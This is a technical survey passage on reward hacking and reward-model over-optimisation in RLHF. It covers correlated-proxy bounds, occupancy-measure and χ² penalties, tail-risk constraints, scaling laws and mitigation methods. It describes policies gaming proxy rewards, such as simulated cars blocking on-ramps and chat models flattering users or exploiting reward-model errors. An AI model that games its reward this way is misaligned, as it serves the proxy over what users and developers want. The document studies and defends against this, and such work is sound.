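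Among these theorems' conditions, language models most clearly violate the assumption that reward is linear in fixed features. Zhu and colleagues note that InstructGPT's reward training can adjust the features as well as the last layer, but they hold the features fixed for simplicity. The 2026 paper also assumes that the features of all the responses to a prompt are linearly independent, so a prompt can have no more responses than there are features. It warns that its bounds may miss risks when human preferences are complex and nonlinear. Feature coverage is more plausible, at least for new prompts that resemble the training prompts, because a large model represents similar requests in similar ways. Nobody in this line of work has measured feature coverage on a deployed model.

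## When the learned reward is only correlated with the true reward

The coverage theorem depends on the largest probability ratio that the policy could reach, which makes it uninformative for language models. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) assumes only that the learned reward correlates with the true reward on the reference policy's own behaviour. It measures how far the policy moves from the reference by the χ² divergence, which uses an average ratio rather than the largest one. The resulting bound and its weak points can be worked out by hand.

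### Reward hacking as falling below the reference

Researchers use "reward hacking" loosely to describe a policy that does well on its training reward and badly on what its designers wanted. This definition is too broad. It includes a policy trained on the negative of the true reward, which nobody would call hacking because that reward was never a plausible proxy. It could also include a model that gives mediocre answers, though such a model has not obviously hacked anything. A usable definition needs criteria for which rewards count as reasonable proxies and how bad the outcome must be.

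Laidlaw and colleagues answer both questions by comparison with a base policy, which in RLHF is π_ref. They call a proxy reward *r-correlated* if its correlation with the true reward is r > 0 over the states and actions that the base policy produces. In RLHF, a state is a prompt and an action is a response. The correlation r is different from the rewards r* and r̂. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy ends with a lower true reward than the base policy, J(π) < J(π_ref).

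By this definition, the three-response policy at β = 0.05 is reward hacking and the one at β = 0.1 is not, although both overuse the overrated response C. The threshold matches the floor in the RLHF guarantee, but it may seem lenient, because a chat model that flatters its users would not count as reward hacking if it still beat its base model on average. The definition also allows realistic proxies. It requires only correlation with the true reward, so a proxy can be very wrong about responses the base policy rarely produces. An earlier definition of an "unhackable" proxy, by Skalse and colleagues in 2022, turned out to admit only rescaled copies of the true reward.

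### Deriving the bound

Standardise both rewards under the reference policy, so that each has mean 0 and variance 1 there. Call the results ẑ for the proxy and z* for the true reward. Because their correlation is r, we can split the true reward into two parts:

z* = r·ẑ + √(1−r²)·u

Here u is what the proxy misses. Under π_ref it has mean 0 and variance 1 and no correlation with ẑ.

Now average both sides over the new policy π. The left side becomes the true improvement over the reference, in standard deviations, and the first term on the right becomes r times the proxy improvement. The remaining term contains E_π[u], which the optimiser cannot see. To limit it, write w for the probability ratio π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x). Since u averages zero under the reference, E_π[u] is the reference average of (w − 1)·u. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the size of such an average to the product of the two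 factors' root mean squares, which are √χ² for w − 1 and 1 for u. So E_π[u] is at least −√χ², and

**true improvement ≥ r × (proxy improvement) − √(1−r²)·√χ²**

Suppose r = 0.8, so √(1−r²) = 0.6, and the proxy gain is one standard deviation. If the policy achieves that gain at χ² = 1, the guarantee is 0.8 − 0.6 = +0.2. If the same gain requires χ² = 4, the guarantee is 0.8 − 1.2 = −0.4, and the policy may be worse than the one it started from.

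Laidlaw and colleagues run the argument in the other direction, splitting the proxy into a part that follows the true reward and a part that doesn't. Their theorem reads

true improvement ≥ (proxy improvement − √(1−r²)·√χ²) / r

which gives +0.5 and −0.25 for the same two cases. Dividing by r might seem to reward a bad proxy, but a lower r also raises the penalty, and they show that this form can never promise more than (1 − √(1−r²))/r times √χ². At r = 0.8 that factor is one half.

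The floor on true reward is above the reference policy's true reward when the proxy gain exceeds √(1−r²)·√χ². By Cauchy–Schwarz, the proxy gain can be at most √χ², so the policy must achieve more than a fraction √(1−r²) of the largest proxy gain possible at its distance from the reference policy. That fraction is 31% for r = 0.95, 60% for r = 0.8 and 92% for r = 0.4, so hardly any policy qualifies when the proxy is weakly correlated with the true reward.

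In the three-response example, r is 0.949. The theorem gives a lower bound on the true score of 0.635 for β = 0.1 and 0.345 for β = 0.05, and the actual scores are 0.639 and 0.350. These bounds are far tighter than the coverage theorem's, but the example is unusually favorable because, with only three responses, very few true rewards have the right correlation with the proxy. A language model has many more possible responses, so u can vary much more.

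### Who knows r?

The theorem takes r as given, but r is hard to estimate. In the three-response example, a sample of 500 reference responses has a 61% chance of containing no C, the only response that the reward model gets wrong. On a sample without C, the reward model's scores would have a correlation of exactly 1 with perfect human scores, and the formula would then set the penalty to zero. Rare, overrated responses therefore remain a problem, because developers must estimate r from samples in which those responses seldom appear.

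The unknown constant c(x), which offsets the learned reward on each prompt, was harmless in the basic inequality, but it doesn't cancel in a correlation computed over all prompts together. If the reward model is perfect apart from these offsets, and they vary across prompts as much as the true reward does but independently of it, r is only 0.71, even though every gain in learned reward is an equal gain in true reward.

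For single-turn RLHF, the remedy is to subtract from each reward its average for that prompt under π_ref before computing r, which leaves the improvements unchanged. The same problem appears in one of the counterexamples Laidlaw and colleagues construct to show that their lower bound sometimes can't rise above zero. The policy has a real choice in only one of two starting states. Both rewards prefer the same action there, but the proxy's variation between the states counts as error.

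If the theorem's lower bound for a policy is above zero, that policy has a higher true reward than the base policy. No general condition ensures that such a policy exists. When none does, the base policy maximises the bound, so optimising the bound avoids reward hacking but doesn't improve the true reward.

### Occupancy measures

*Correlated Proxies* covers agents that act over many steps as well as chat models. For an agent, the relevant distribution is the *occupancy measure*, which is how often the policy is in each state and takes each action there, with later steps discounted by a factor γ per step and the total scaled to one. A policy's average reward is the average of the reward over its occupancy measure, so the derivation above applies unchanged, with w as the ratio of two occupancy measures.

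RLHF's usual penalty compares the new policy's action probabilities with the reference policy's in the states the new policy visits. On a long task, this penalty can miss most of the change in behavior. Suppose the reference policy takes some irreversible action with probability 0.0001 at every step, and the new policy takes it with probability 0.001. The KL divergence between their action distributions is only about 0.0014 nats per step. After 1,000 steps, the reference policy has taken the irreversible action in about 10% of runs and the new policy in about 63%.

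Laidlaw and colleagues find the same pattern in a simulator of patients with type 1 diabetes. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step stays close to the reference in its actions, but the patients' typical glucose levels drift far outside the healthy range. They also prove that, in general, almost all penalties on action distributions fail to give a lower bound on true improvement.

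The reason for choosing χ² over KL is the same as before: KL lets rare behaviour become common cheaply.

For a chat model that gives one response to one prompt, the two kinds of penalty are the same because the prompts don't depend on the policy. They differ once a model holds long conversations or uses tools, because its earlier actions affect what it sees next.

### Four environments

An occupancy measure has no formula that an algorithm can evaluate directly, so the method in *Correlated Proxies*, Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization (ORPO), trains a second network to distinguish the new policy's states and actions from the reference policy's. The network's output estimates the log ratio of the two occupancy measures, and ORPO subtracts a penalty based on this estimate from the proxy reward.

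The researchers tested it where optimising a plausible proxy is known to go wrong:

- In a traffic simulator, a few autonomous cars share the road with human drivers. The true reward is shorter commuting time, and the proxy rewards average speed. Without a penalty, the autonomous cars block the on-ramps so that the highway flows freely.
- In a simulated pandemic, the policy sets the level of lockdown, and the proxy leaves out the political cost of its decisions.
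- In the diabetes simulator, the true reward is the patient's health, and the proxy puts the cost of insulin first.
- In the RLHF test, a small reward model is the proxy and a larger one stands in for the true reward.

In all four settings, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the base policy, but the correlation broke down when the proxy was optimised without restriction. The table gives the median true reward over five random seeds, using the best penalty strength for each method. Traffic and glucose scores are in thousands, and higher scores are better in every column.

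| Policy | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| KL between actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 |
| χ² between actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 |
| χ² between occupancies | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | same as above |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | not run |

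The case for occupancy measures is strongest in the glucose simulator, where the occupancy penalty achieves 86% of the improvement that training on the true reward would bring, while penalties on actions leave the policy no better than the base policy. In the traffic simulator, the occupancy penalty achieves 84%, but an action penalty does nearly as well. In the pandemic simulator, the policy trained with the occupancy penalty avoids reward hacking but achieves only 11% of the possible improvement.

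The case for χ² over KL is weaker. In the RLHF test, the two differ by 0.13, which is less than the KL result's standard deviation of 0.27 across seeds. In the pandemic test, a KL penalty on states alone got the best score (−10.24). In the traffic test, a χ² penalty on states alone scored −2.18, barely above the base policy and well below the ordinary action penalty. However, χ² tended to work over a wider range of penalty strengths than KL.

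The design limits what the RLHF column can show in two ways. The larger reward model only stands in for human judgement, and the researchers did not train a policy on it because they found that a policy could hack it too with enough optimisation. They also used the true reward to choose each method's best penalty strength, which a developer could not do.

### Training against the worst correlated reward

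If a developer knows only the proxy and its correlation with the true reward, many true rewards are possible. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) presents a way to train the policy to do as well as it can under the worst of them.

The worst reward has a simple description. In the split above, it is the one whose missing part u is lowest exactly where the policy has raised its probabilities for no reason that the proxy explains. Since u has no correlation with ẑ, any shift that follows the proxy itself gives u nothing to exploit. If p is the proxy improvement, that shift accounts for p² of the χ² divergence, and only the rest can do harm. This gives their Theorem 1, again in standardised units:

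**true improvement ≥ r·p − √(1−r²)·√(χ² − p²)**

The three bounds compare as follows for r = 0.8 and a proxy gain of 1:

| Bound | χ² = 1 | χ² = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| First derivation above | +0.20 | −0.40 |
| Laidlaw and colleagues | +0.50 | −0.25 |
| Liu and colleagues | +0.80 | −0.24 |

At χ² = 1, the largest possible proxy gain is 1, and a policy can reach it only by changing every probability in proportion to the standardised proxy. The true gain is then exactly 0.8, which equals the 2026 theorem's lower bound. That bound is positive when p > √(1−r²)·√χ², the same condition as in *Correlated Proxies*. The theorem therefore guarantees a larger gain for policies that already met this condition, but it doesn't extend the guarantee of improvement to any others.

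It behaves differently as a training objective, however. Liu and colleagues report higher worst-case returns than ORPO's, and competitive true rewards, in the same environments as before and a small gridworld. Their method maximises worst-case return, so the advantage on that measure is expected. For a more independent test, they drew 1,000 possible reward functions at each of several correlations in the traffic and pandemic environments. Their policy had the highest average and the lowest variance over a wide range of correlations.

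They also found that, in practice, ORPO's second network received too few training updates. It therefore underestimated how far the policy had strayed, and the policy visited states and actions that the reference never produced. A correlation measured under π_ref does not constrain the reward there, so the worst case is unboundedly bad. These visits fell sharply when the researchers trained the network more thoroughly. The network detected no such visits in the pandemic and glucose environments, but the researchers suspect that it may have missed them. Their worst-case scores exclude runs with known visits of this kind.

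The new method also requires a value for r, and Liu and colleagues note that there is no principled way to choose one. They trained policies with several values and kept the value whose policy had the best worst-case return. This selected r = 0.9 for glucose, 0.7 for the pandemic, 0.4 for RLHF and 0.3 for traffic. The procedure doesn't use the true reward, but at r = 0.4 a policy must achieve 92% of the possible proxy gain before the theorem guarantees any improvement.

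### χ² in preference learning

Huang and colleagues built the combined χ² and KL penalty discussed earlier into χ²-Preference Optimization (χPO), a method that learns directly from comparisons. χPO changes one line of DPO, replacing the implicit reward β·log w with β·(w + log w), where w is again the ratio of response probabilities.

Because of the extra w, χPO needs a much larger difference in implicit reward than DPO does to produce a large ratio. At β = 0.05, for a response to become 496 times as likely as under the reference, as response C was in the example, DPO needs its implicit reward to be only 0.31 higher than that of a response whose probability stays the same. χPO needs a difference of about 25, which no comparison data could justify if the rewards run from 0 to 1.

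The new formula comes from the same inversion as DPO's, applied to the optimal policy under the sum of the KL and χ² penalties. The KL penalty is needed because, under χ² alone, the optimal policy gives some responses a probability of exactly zero, and their rewards can't be recovered from that probability. χPO also clips the difference between two implicit rewards at twice the maximum reward.

This is the method behind the guarantee against every well-covered comparator π*. Let C be 1 + χ²(π*‖π_ref), and let n be the number of comparisons. Up to constants, the shortfall against π* is at most

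√(C/n) + β·C + 1/(β·n)

The second term is the reward lost because a large β holds the policy near the reference. The last is the loss from errors in the implicit reward, which grows as β falls. A suitable β balances them and leaves a shortfall of order √(C/n), but the ideal β depends on quantities that nobody can compute from the data. The hidden constants are also large, and one of them is e raised to twice the maximum reward, or about 22,000 for a maximum reward of 5. The rates matter more here than the constants. In one constructed example, χPO's shortfall falls as 1/√n, while DPO's falls only as 1/log n however one tunes it.

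On Reddit summaries the methods compared like this:

| β | Passes over the data | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

DPO's performance collapses at the lower β, while χPO's barely changes. The comparison somewhat favours χPO, because at equal β it applies DPO's penalty plus another one. Both methods do best at the standard setting, one pass with β = 0.05, where their results are within a standard error of each other. On this evidence, χPO mainly protects developers who train too long or penalise too little. Any improvement in the best attainable quality is too small to detect with three seeds.

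### An average can hide rare harm

Like the basic floor, all these bounds concern only the average true reward, but many people who worry about deployed models care more about the worst responses. Suppose every response from the reference policy does 1 unit of harm, while a new policy does no harm in 99 responses out of 100 and 50 units in the hundredth. The new policy's average harm is 0.5 units, half the reference's. But if 50 units represents detailed instructions for a suicide, most people would not consider the new policy an improvement.

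A limit on χ² gives some protection against this, because the Cauchy–Schwarz step also applies to the probability of any single kind of event. If the reference produces some severe harm with probability q, the new policy produces it with probability at most q + √(q(1−q)·χ²). At χ² = 1, a harm that occurs once in a million responses can become at most about a thousand times more common. A KL limit of one nat would let a similarly rare harm rise to about one in ten responses. The χ² limit is a much better safeguard, but a possible thousandfold increase is still not reassuring when the harm is catastrophic.

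*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) addresses the tail directly. It builds on Safe RLHF, a 2023 method by Dai and colleagues, which trains a reward model on judgements of helpfulness and a separate cost model on judgements of harm, then maximises reward subject to a limit on the *average* cost. The new method, Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD), is designed to make the learned policy's whole distribution of costs no worse than the reference policy's.

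The formal notion is *first-order stochastic dominance*. The learned policy meets it if, for every threshold t,

P(cost > t under π̂) ≤ P(cost > t under π_ref)

Equivalently, every quantile of the policy's cost, such as the median or the 99th percentile, must be no higher than the same quantile of the reference's cost. The policy with the rare cost of 50 fails this condition because its cost exceeds 1 in one response out of a hundred, while the reference's never does.

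Dominance implies that the average cost and every *spectral risk measure* are lower or equal. A spectral risk measure is a weighted average of the cost quantiles that gives worse outcomes at least as much weight as better ones. One example is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost of the worst responses, here the worst tenth.

### How RAD enforces it, and how far

Dominance is a yes-or-no condition on infinitely many thresholds, which gives an optimiser nothing to follow. RAD therefore adds up the quantile gaps where the learned policy is *better*:

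G = ∫₀¹ max(Q_ref(q) − Q_π̂(q), 0) dq

where Q(q) is the cost at quantile q. It requires G to be at least some value κ. During training, the algorithm samples responses, scores them with the cost model, sorts the scores into quantiles and compares these with the reference's. Matching two sets of scores at the least total cost is an optimal transport problem, and a smoothed version of it has gradients that an ordinary policy-gradient method can use. An adjustable multiplier then sets how heavily the constraint weighs against the reward. By weighting the quantiles unequally, developers can concentrate on the tail.

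The constraint is weaker than the dominance condition that motivates it. A quantile at which the learned policy is worse adds nothing to G, however much worse it is. In the example, G is 0.99 whether the rare response has a cost of 50 or 1,000. In the second case the average cost is 10, ten times the reference's, and the policy still meets a constraint of κ = 0.9. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in their theory, where the promised reduction in risk is κ minus the sum of the quantile gaps in the wrong direction. The full guarantee therefore holds only if those gaps vanish. They report that the gaps typically approach zero near the end of training, but the constraint doesn't force them to. Limiting these gaps directly would express dominance better.

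The experiments used Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, fine-tuned with reward and cost models that were trained on BeaverTails, a dataset with separate human judgements of helpfulness and harm. The first results column below gives the share of responses to BeaverTails test prompts that the same cost model rated safe. The second column gives results on HarmBench, a set of adversarial harmful requests not used in training, where GPT-4o-mini judged which of two responses was less harmful.

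| Policy | Safe responses | HarmBench against Safe RLHF (win / tie / loss) |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised reference | 55% | 11.5 / 20.4 / 68.1 |
| Safe RLHF | 93% | |
| RAD, all quantiles equal | 92% | 38.0 / 22.2 / 39.8 |
| RAD, worst tenth only (CVaR) | 97% | 28.6 / 46.5 / 24.9 |
| RAD, exponential weights | 96% | 28.0 / 52.2 / 19.9 |
| RAD, power weights | 96% | 30.4 / 48.9 / 20.7 |

With equal weights, the version closest to plain dominance, RAD does no better than limiting average cost. Its modest gains come from weighting the tail. Power weights have the clearest lead on HarmBench, about ten points, with a standard deviation under three for both wins and losses. A variant that targets only the 90th percentile produced 88% safe responses, with a standard deviation of ten points.

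### The price of the stronger condition

Protecting against the worst responses can make a policy worse on average. The CVaR policy had a lower cost than Safe RLHF in the worst tenth of its responses but a higher average cost over all of them. The policies with CVaR weights, linear weights and the single-percentile target were less helpful than Safe RLHF by the reward model's scores, while those with exponential, power and equal weights were about as helpful. RAD ran on two GPUs, compared with four for Safe RLHF, because it trains no separate value network.

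True dominance would be a stricter requirement than any in these experiments. It rejects a policy that lowers the cost of 999 responses in a thousand but slightly raises the cost of the last one, whatever the total benefit. Many pairs of policies can't be ranked this way because each is better at some thresholds, so a developer who insisted on dominance might have to keep the reference policy.

The condition can also fail to detect harm. RAD pools the costs of all training prompts into one distribution, so a policy could become more harmful to users in distress and less harmful to people asking about burglary, and still satisfy the condition. The costs come from a learned model, whose errors matter most in the tail, where it had the fewest training examples. The quantiles are estimated from sampled responses, so a harm that occurs once in 100,000 responses will be missing from almost every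 training batch, and no weighting of the quantiles can correct for its absence.

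## Reward model over-optimisation: the error term measured

Theorems give an upper bound on the error term in the RLHF guarantee, but the bound is usually too high to be useful for a language model. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the error itself in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. As they optimised language models harder against a reward model, the true score rose, levelled off and then fell, while the learned reward kept rising. They call this *over-optimisation*.

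The kinds of prompts stayed the same throughout, but the responses drifted away from those in the reward model's training data. This difference is a *response shift*, and it can undo the gains of RLHF even when the kinds of prompts are familiar.

### A reward model in place of people

Tracking the true reward during training would take an enormous number of human judgements, so Gao and colleagues used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred. They then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels and optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy.

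In this report's notation, the gold score is r* and the proxy score is r̂. The researchers shifted both so that the starting policy averaged zero. A policy's average gold score is therefore its true lead over the reference, J(π̂) − J(π_ref), and the gap between its average proxy and gold scores is the error term, E_π̂[e] − E_ref[e].

They optimised using reinforcement learning with PPO and using *best-of-n sampling*, in which the starting model generates n responses and the one the proxy scores highest is selected. Best-of-n needs no training, and its KL from the starting policy is log n − (n−1)/n, which gives 3.6 nats for n = 100 and 5.9 for n = 1,000.

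### Where the true score peaks

With d = √KL, two simple curves fit the gold scores:

- best-of-n: R(d) = d(a − b·d)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b·log d)

The constants a and b differ between methods and reward models. Gao and colleagues chose the first curve using data up to n = 1,000, and it still predicted well when they tested it at n = 60,000, or 10 nats. The second curve is less reliable near the origin, where its slope is infinite.

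The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/2b and returns to the starting policy's score at d = a/b, which is twice the distance and four times the KL. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and returns to the starting policy's score at e times that distance, or about 7.4 times the KL. Beyond the distance where its curve returns to the starting score, each method produces a policy that scores lower than the one it started from.

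If best-of-n peaks at n = 100, its gain over the base policy falls to zero at an n of about 5 million, which is more samples than anyone would draw. Reinforcement learning carries more risk. Without a penalty, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so a run would lose all its gains if its total length were 2.7 times the time it took to reach the peak. These figures are extrapolations from fitted curves, but the unpenalised RLHF run in *Correlated Proxies* ended far below its base policy, which shows that such a loss can happen.

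Ordinary noise in the reward model cannot explain the fall in the gold score. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, both normally distributed. When the proxy score rises, the gold score rises by a fraction of that amount equal to its share of the total variance, or one half if the two variances are equal. Noise of this kind therefore slows the gold score's rise but never reverses it. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to patterns that hold in the reward model's training data but fail outside it. For instance, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep scoring longer answers higher after extra length has stopped helping.

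### Reward-model size, data and the KL penalty

Larger reward models delay the fall. In reinforcement learning, a was nearly the same for proxies of every size, while b fell smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the parameter count. The position of the peak depends exponentially on a/b, so a small change in b moves it a long way. If a/b is 2, the peak is at 7.4 nats, and lowering b by a fifth moves it to 20 nats.

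More data also improved the results, but the improvement didn't follow a simple formula. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of all sizes barely beat chance. Using four times as many comparisons improved the results substantially, but training for four passes over the same comparisons did not.

Policy size had little effect on over-optimisation. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than the smaller one because it started from a higher score, but it peaked at almost the same KL and had almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores.

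The finding about the KL penalty is the most awkward for the standard account of RLHF. Gao and colleagues turned the penalty off in most runs. When they turned it on, the gold score depended only on the KL that the policy had reached, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping early. At a given KL, penalised policies had higher proxy scores and no higher gold scores, which means a *larger* error term. (The researchers warn that this result may be sensitive to their training settings.)

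A gold reward model is also a poor substitute for a person in some cases. One test question was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. Out of 10 answers, the one a small proxy scored highest was "A sponge". The top answer out of 100 was about a tornado, with a far higher proxy score and a negative gold score. The top answer out of 30,000 was about a pothole, and its gold score was slightly higher than the sponge's. This design cannot detect errors that the gold model shares with its proxies, or any gap between what labellers choose and what they want.

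### What later experiments found

The 2022 experiments used GPT-3 models, but later work has found the same rise and fall with newer ones. In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) trained a small Qwen2.5 model without a KL penalty. Its gold score peaked at 27 nats under PPO and at 39 under GRPO, a variant that compares each response with others to the same prompt. At both peaks, the learned reward was at least about twice the gold score.

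Over-optimisation also occurs in DPO and similar methods, which do not use a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measures it using win rates judged by GPT-4 instead of a gold score. The 2022 curve for reinforcement learning fits these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL. A quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-n curve, fits about as well as the 2022 curve, so the evidence for over-optimisation here is stronger than the evidence for a particular formula. Over-optimisation persisted after correcting for length.

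In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias supplied the missing scaling law for data in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000. They measured the highest gold score attainable with each proxy on 128 held-out prompts.

Their theory treats the rewards of possible responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A policy within K nats of the starting policy can then gain at most σ√(2K). The data set a second ceiling. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which a share p is relevant to any given prompt, and even a perfect judge could do no better than pick the best of those. Together these give

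**gain ≤ σ√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})**

The bound holds regardless of how developers train the reward model. It implies a KL budget of about log(pM), since a larger budget cannot increase the gain. It also implies sharply diminishing returns to labelling, because going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √log M by only 40%.

For the smallest proxy, √log M explains 99.2% of the variation in peak scores, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. Plain log M explains 99.0%, so the two logarithmic forms can be told apart only with the larger proxies. The number of comparisons rose with the number of prompts in this experiment, so the curve may reflect either.

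The theory can explain a plateau but not a decline, because its lower bound uses an ideal proxy that gives each response its expected reward given the data, and optimising such a proxy never lowers the expected true reward. The experiments used only best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled responses. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n for the same gain, so log(pM) nats may be the wrong budget for PPO.

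The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) cites the 2022 curves to support the claim that reward hacking is a structural instability of training on proxies "under scale". The citation is fair if "scale" means the amount of optimisation, but misleading if it means model size, since larger reward models reduced over-optimisation and a larger policy did not worsen it. Gao and colleagues did warn that their curves may not hold for models that can actively manipulate the reward model, which theirs could not.

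### When limiting KL fails

All of these experiments describe policies that optimisers happened to find, so they don't show everything a KL limit permits. Kwa and colleagues showed that with heavy-tailed errors, a policy can gain a very large learned reward with almost no KL divergence, and a short calculation explains why.

Take all the responses that the reward model scores above some high threshold t, and raise their combined probability to 1/t. This adds about one point or more to the average learned reward. If their original probability was p, the KL cost is about (1/t)·log(1/(t·p)). Everything depends on how quickly p shrinks as t grows:

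| Chance of a score above t | KL cost at t = 1,000 | KL cost at t = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| t⁻³ (heavy tail) | 0.013 nats | 0.00003 nats |
| e⁻ᵗ (exponential tail) | 0.99 nats | 1.00 nats |

If the reward model's scores have a heavy tail, meaning one that shrinks more slowly than any exponential, a policy can raise its average score by any amount while its KL from the reference stays near zero. But if the true reward has a light tail, such a policy must have nearly the same average true reward as the reference, so almost all of the gain is error in the reward model.

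KL regularisation works much better if errors are both light-tailed and independent of the true reward. The optimal policy multiplies each reference probability by exp(r̂/β), which equals exp(r*/β) times exp(e/β). If e is independent of r*, the second factor changes the distribution of e but cancels out of the distribution of r*. Lowering β then raises the true reward just as it would with a perfect reward model, and Kwa and colleagues prove that the true reward grows without limit if it has no maximum.

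Independence between the reward model's error and the true reward is a strong assumption. In one of their counterexamples, the true reward is normal with a variance of 1. The reward model scores very good and very bad responses exactly right, but its errors on middling ones are normal with a variance of 4. The errors average zero at every level of quality. Yet the highest scores go almost entirely to middling responses with large positive errors, and as selection for high scores gets stronger, the average true reward returns to its starting value.

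Kwa and colleagues found evidence of light tails in two open reward models, with about 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The smaller model's scores for random strings looked roughly normal, as did the larger model's scores for text written by a Llama chat model. An outlier made the larger model's scores for random strings ambiguous. They also searched for strings with extreme scores. A policy that produced the highest-scoring string in 1% of its responses would diverge from the reference policy by 13 nats and raise its average score by only about 0.02, so the string is not an efficient exploit. This is decent evidence against heavy tails in two small models, though a light-tailed reward does not strictly prove that the errors are light-tailed, and a stronger search might find strings that are easier to exploit.

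But over-optimisation occurred in the other experiments despite light tails. Kwa and colleagues suspect that a reward model's errors depend on response quality, so that the responses it overrates most tend to be bad. This was true in the three-response example, where the only overrated response was also the worst.

Even when the reward model's errors have light tails, a KL limit may be too loose to help. Wang and colleagues use a standard inequality that bounds the average error under a new policy by the policy's KL from the reference plus a term that is finite only if the reference policy's errors have light enough tails. For normal errors with mean zero and standard deviation s, the tightest form of this bound is s√(2·KL). At 27 nats, where PPO peaked, the bound allows the reward model to overrate responses by an average of more than seven standard deviations.

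### Remedies and their measured effects

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, guard against an unreliable reward model by choosing the policy that does best against an adversarial one, which must fit the human comparisons while giving the policy as little reward as possible. As with the pessimism of Zhu and colleagues, the policy gains nothing where comparisons are missing. With N comparisons, the chosen policy's shortfall against any policy that the data cover well is of order C²/√N, where C is the coverage coefficient of the policy it is compared with.

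Under mild conditions this reduces to DPO's loss plus the ordinary supervised loss on good responses. If the data contain a single comparison, in which a beats b, DPO's loss alone can leave half the probability on an unseen response c, whereas the supervised term moves all of it to a. In tests on two 7-billion-parameter chat models, the combined loss did better than DPO on MT-Bench and AlpacaEval 2.0, and it greatly reduced DPO's tendency to lower the probability of responses that people had preferred. However, benchmark scores are only indirect evidence about the error term.

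Another approach keeps the policy close to the responses the reward model was trained on. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) propose Behavior-Supported Policy Optimization (BSPO) in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*. BSPO trains the reward model to predict the next token of its training responses as well as to score them. During reinforcement learning, a token that is impossible under the model's predictions gets the lowest possible value, and other tokens keep their usual values.

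There is good evidence that this test identifies the responses the proxy is more likely to misjudge. The proxy agreed with the gold model on 75.9% of pairs whose responses used only supported tokens, but on only 58.1% of pairs with unsupported tokens, which is not far above chance. In training, the gold score kept rising under BSPO with proxies of three sizes, while most of the alternatives over-optimised. BSPO also remained safe at larger KL distances than a KL penalty did. But its theorem guarantees steady improvement only in *learned* reward within the supported region, where the proxy still disagrees with the gold model on about one pair in four.

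Wang and colleagues argue that assuming the worst can be too cautious. For each prompt, they consider every reward function within a total distance δ of the learned one (they use a Wasserstein distance). Standard robust optimisation maximises the policy's lowest possible *value* over that set. The worst case then subtracts δ from the policy's most frequent response, so the policy spreads its probability without regard to which responses score well. Wang and colleagues instead minimise the largest possible *regret*, the gap in value between the policy and the best policy for the same reward function. The worst case then adds δ to a high-scoring response that the policy neglects, so the policy spreads its probability among the high-scoring responses. In practice, they add a bonus to the reward in GRPO and increase δ as the policy moves away from its starting point.

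They compared the methods with the same small policy and proxy, over five seeds:

| Method | Peak gold score | Learned reward at the peak | KL at the peak (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.20 | 2.35 | 27.2 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 2.80 | 38.8 |
| Several reward models, minus their disagreement | 1.00 | 2.66 | 36.2 |
| BSPO | 0.96 | 2.83 | 42.2 |
| Worst-case value | 0.79 | 2.55 | 33.3 |
| Worst-case regret | 1.43 | 2.53 | 32.5 |

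The regret method's peak is 13% above GRPO's, a modest gain, and its learned reward still far exceeds its gold score. Wang and colleagues also set δ and tuned other settings using stronger reward models, which a developer may not have.

Their theoretical case for regret over value assumes that the proxy ranks responses correctly, and over-optimisation puts that assumption in doubt. The exact regret rule does not account for how rare a response is under the reference policy. In the three-response example, it would give the overrated response at least a third of the probability at any δ, and the true score would always be below the reference policy's. The practical algorithm has some protection because it starts from the reference policy and learns only from responses it samples.

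BSPO performs poorly here, which conflicts with the results of Dai and colleagues, who trained a much larger policy and used larger language models as proxies. The table also reports only the best point of each run, whereas BSPO's main claimed advantage is that the score does not fall after its peak. A developer without a gold model cannot tell when the score peaks, so avoiding the fall may matter more than reaching a higher peak.

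BSPO also needs each prompt to have some responses that the reward model can score reliably. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that a prompt unlike those in the comparison data may have none.

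## A 2026 bound for prompts that differ after deployment

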